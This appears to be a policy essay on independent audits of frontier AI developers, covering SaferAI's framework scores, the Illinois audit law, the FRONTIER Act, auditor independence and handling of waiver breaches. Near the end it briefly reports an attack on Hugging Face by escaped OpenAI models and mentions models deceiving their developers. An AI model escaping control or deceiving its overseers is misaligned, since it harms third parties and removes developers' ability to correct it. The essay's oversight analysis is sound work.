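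The overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The results on oversight were particularly low:

- Internal audit: seven of the twelve companies scored 0%, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, for stating that its framework is subject to independent internal audit. It was unclear whether those auditors would examine the risks themselves or only check that staff had followed procedure.
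- Risk officers: nine companies scored 0% for having an executive responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, but its framework did not make clear whether this person makes the decisions or independently challenges them.
- External audit: G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, scored 90% for promising yearly outside audits of its compliance. Anthropic scored 75% for reviews about once a year, which covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".
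- Publication: all twelve scored 0% for promising to let outside evaluators write and publish their findings without interference.

These scores measure what companies wrote down, not what they do. A company may have an excellent audit department that its framework never mentions, or it may break its promises. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Still, if a company says nothing about internal audit, outsiders have no commitment to hold it to. Immature technology is also an unlikely explanation for the low scores. A framework that combined the best governance promises of all twelve companies would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%, and most of these practices have existed in banking and aviation for decades.

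SaferAI disclosed that it had helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall. It also published the reasons for every score, so readers can check whether G42 received favourable treatment. That is a sensible response to a conflict of interest, but an auditor who works from confidential records can't offer readers the same protection.

Some of the frameworks have changed since SaferAI assessed them. Anthropic has replaced version 2.2 of its policy, the version SaferAI assessed. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI now promises to assess the framework at least once every 12 months and to carry out ongoing legal and compliance reviews. If it finds that it has not kept its commitments under the EU Code, it will draw up a plan to correct this. It "may" also consult outside experts. OpenAI promises more here than in the framework SaferAI scored, but its own staff can still do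 all the checking, and it does not promise to publish their findings.

### The first law that requires an audit

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers. California and New York have similar safety laws but no such requirement (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2028, a developer that meets the law's revenue and computing thresholds, which match California's, must hire an outside auditor every year. If it doesn't, the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

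The Illinois General Assembly's bill gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. The auditor's report must describe any material deviation from the requirements and the reason for it, assess the developer's internal controls, and explain the audit's methods. The lead auditor must sign the report.

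Such an audit could reveal that a developer had exceeded a waiver. The law requires developers to follow their own published frameworks, so an auditor who found a model in use without a test that the framework required would have to consider whether this was a material deviation. However, the law does not require the auditor to compile an independent list of deployments. The auditor has to assess whether the developer has "substantially complied", and could conclude that it has after looking only at the models the developer mentioned.

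Audit requirements may spread. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), Virginia has told its officials to study a system of independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check developers' safety. Under the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, the federal government would license such bodies.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would base a developer's duties on its size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, describes two levels of checking. Large developers would undergo yearly audits of whether they followed their own frameworks. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending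 over three years would also need a licensed body to judge whether their framework was good enough.

OpenAI supports the bill's independent reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, but it has not endorsed the whole bill. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, prefers mandatory government review and thinks private audits alone are not enough. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it before then. Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that it was still unclear what the new Congress would do on AI.

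### Can auditors be independent of companies that pay them?

Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient, and a developer that dislikes a report can hire a different firm.

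Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, disclosure of all financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also want research into ways of paying auditors that do not depend on the company under review. A non-profit body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the firms that audit American public companies.

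Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote this idea. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) summarises its case as a belief that AI companies shouldn't grade their own homework. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* calls it an action-oriented think tank that plans a few pilot audits. AVERI is not trying to become the industry's auditor.

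Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2026) proposes giving private bodies a larger role by requiring AI companies to buy oversight from one of several competing private regulators licensed by the government. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* describes this as a three-party model, because the government supervises the regulators and the regulators supervise the companies. Jack Clark has a stake in the outcome because he co-founded Anthropic, which would have to buy this oversight.

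Competition among auditors could improve their methods, but it could also reward leniency, since the companies choose whom to pay. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects to this conflict of interest and instead proposes compulsory liability insurance, under which insurers would assess the risks with their own capital at stake. Weil, a law professor, also contributed to AVERI's paper on auditing, so supporters of outside scrutiny disagree about who should provide it.

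An insurer has good reason to be strict about losses it expects to pay for, but less reason to worry about a catastrophe far larger than its policy. If the policy covers $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether the damage comes to $1 billion or $50 billion. Licensed auditors can examine any risk but may lose little by missing one. A government that relied on either insurers or auditors would need enough experts of its own to notice when the private checks were failing. Hadfield and Freedman accept in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that some tasks belong to the government alone.

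Requiring independence also has a drawback if few firms qualify as assessors. The newsletter amuse on X warns that a shortage could keep new companies out of the market for months. Under the FRONTIER Act, the GAO would examine the assessors every year for capacity, independence and barriers to entry, which would at least show whether a shortage was developing.

### Easy standards and trade secrets

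Even a strict, independent auditor will find little wrong if a framework promises only "appropriate" safeguards. The FRONTIER Act's second level of checking addresses this well for the largest developers, because someone outside the company would judge the framework as well as compliance with it. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to set their own measures and criteria rather than only confirm results from tests the company picked. Auditors can remake some waiver decisions for the same purpose, since this can expose permissions too broad for anyone to exceed.

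Trade secrets are an obstacle to audits, and developers have legitimate reasons to protect model weights and security details. The Illinois law lets developers restrict note-taking, require auditors to work on company premises, and redact the report before it goes to the state. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version, although the developer must keep a copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. The developer therefore decides first which of its failings the regulator can read about. Giving the attorney general the right to inspect the full report in confidence would be a modest correction.

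Secrecy is less of a problem when auditors check a waiver's scope than when they judge safety. An auditor can use hashes, tool lists, user numbers and dates to check that a deployment matches its waiver, and none of these reveals how the company trained the model. Reassessing the safety decision may require confidential test results or access to the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on site, or using AI to summarise it for them.

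They also propose four AI Assurance Levels for how much trust an audit deserves. The first reflects current best practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. The second uses more confidential material and relies less on the company's word. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only the fourth could let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. For now, even a good audit can't rule out that a developer has deliberately hidden a deployment. Independent bills and logs make hiding one harder, but the company usually supplies those too.

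### What should happen after a finding

When an auditor finds a deployment outside its waiver, the company must first decide whether to keep it running. If the missing test concerns severe harm, the company should withdraw the system, or at least return it to the configuration the waiver covers, until someone with authority makes a new decision. If an internal summarising tool has 210 users and its waiver allows 200, promptly asking for a higher limit is enough. The new waiver should start on the day it is signed, because backdating it would hide the period in which nobody had authorised the use.

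The company then needs to find out how long the problem lasted, whom it affected and whether the same mistake occurred elsewhere, since an engineer who switched off a filter in one office may have done so in others. The logs may also show that the unauthorised use caused harm the company should correct, such as wrong decisions on customers' claims. Someone other than the manager responsible for the release should decide when the matter is closed. Otherwise staff may record a problem as closed before anyone has solved it, as happened with Challenger's O-rings.

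When a company breaches the limits of a waiver, whom it tells should depend on who relied on the permission. Customers who chose a product because it had passed a safety review need to know if the version they were using had not. If a regulator granted the waiver, the company should tell the regulator even if nobody was hurt, since the breach is evidence about whether to renew the waiver.

The incident-reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois would almost never require a developer to report that a deployment had merely exceeded its waiver. The three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, and three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude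 that even the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI models arguably did not have to be reported.

Reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, a company is better off assessing less. Waivers would create the same incentive if every breach a company found and reported led to the maximum fine, while breaches nobody looked for went unpunished. A regulator could require the audit in every case, reduce the penalty for breaches a company reports and corrects quickly, and reserve the heaviest penalties for concealment and for repeating the same breach.
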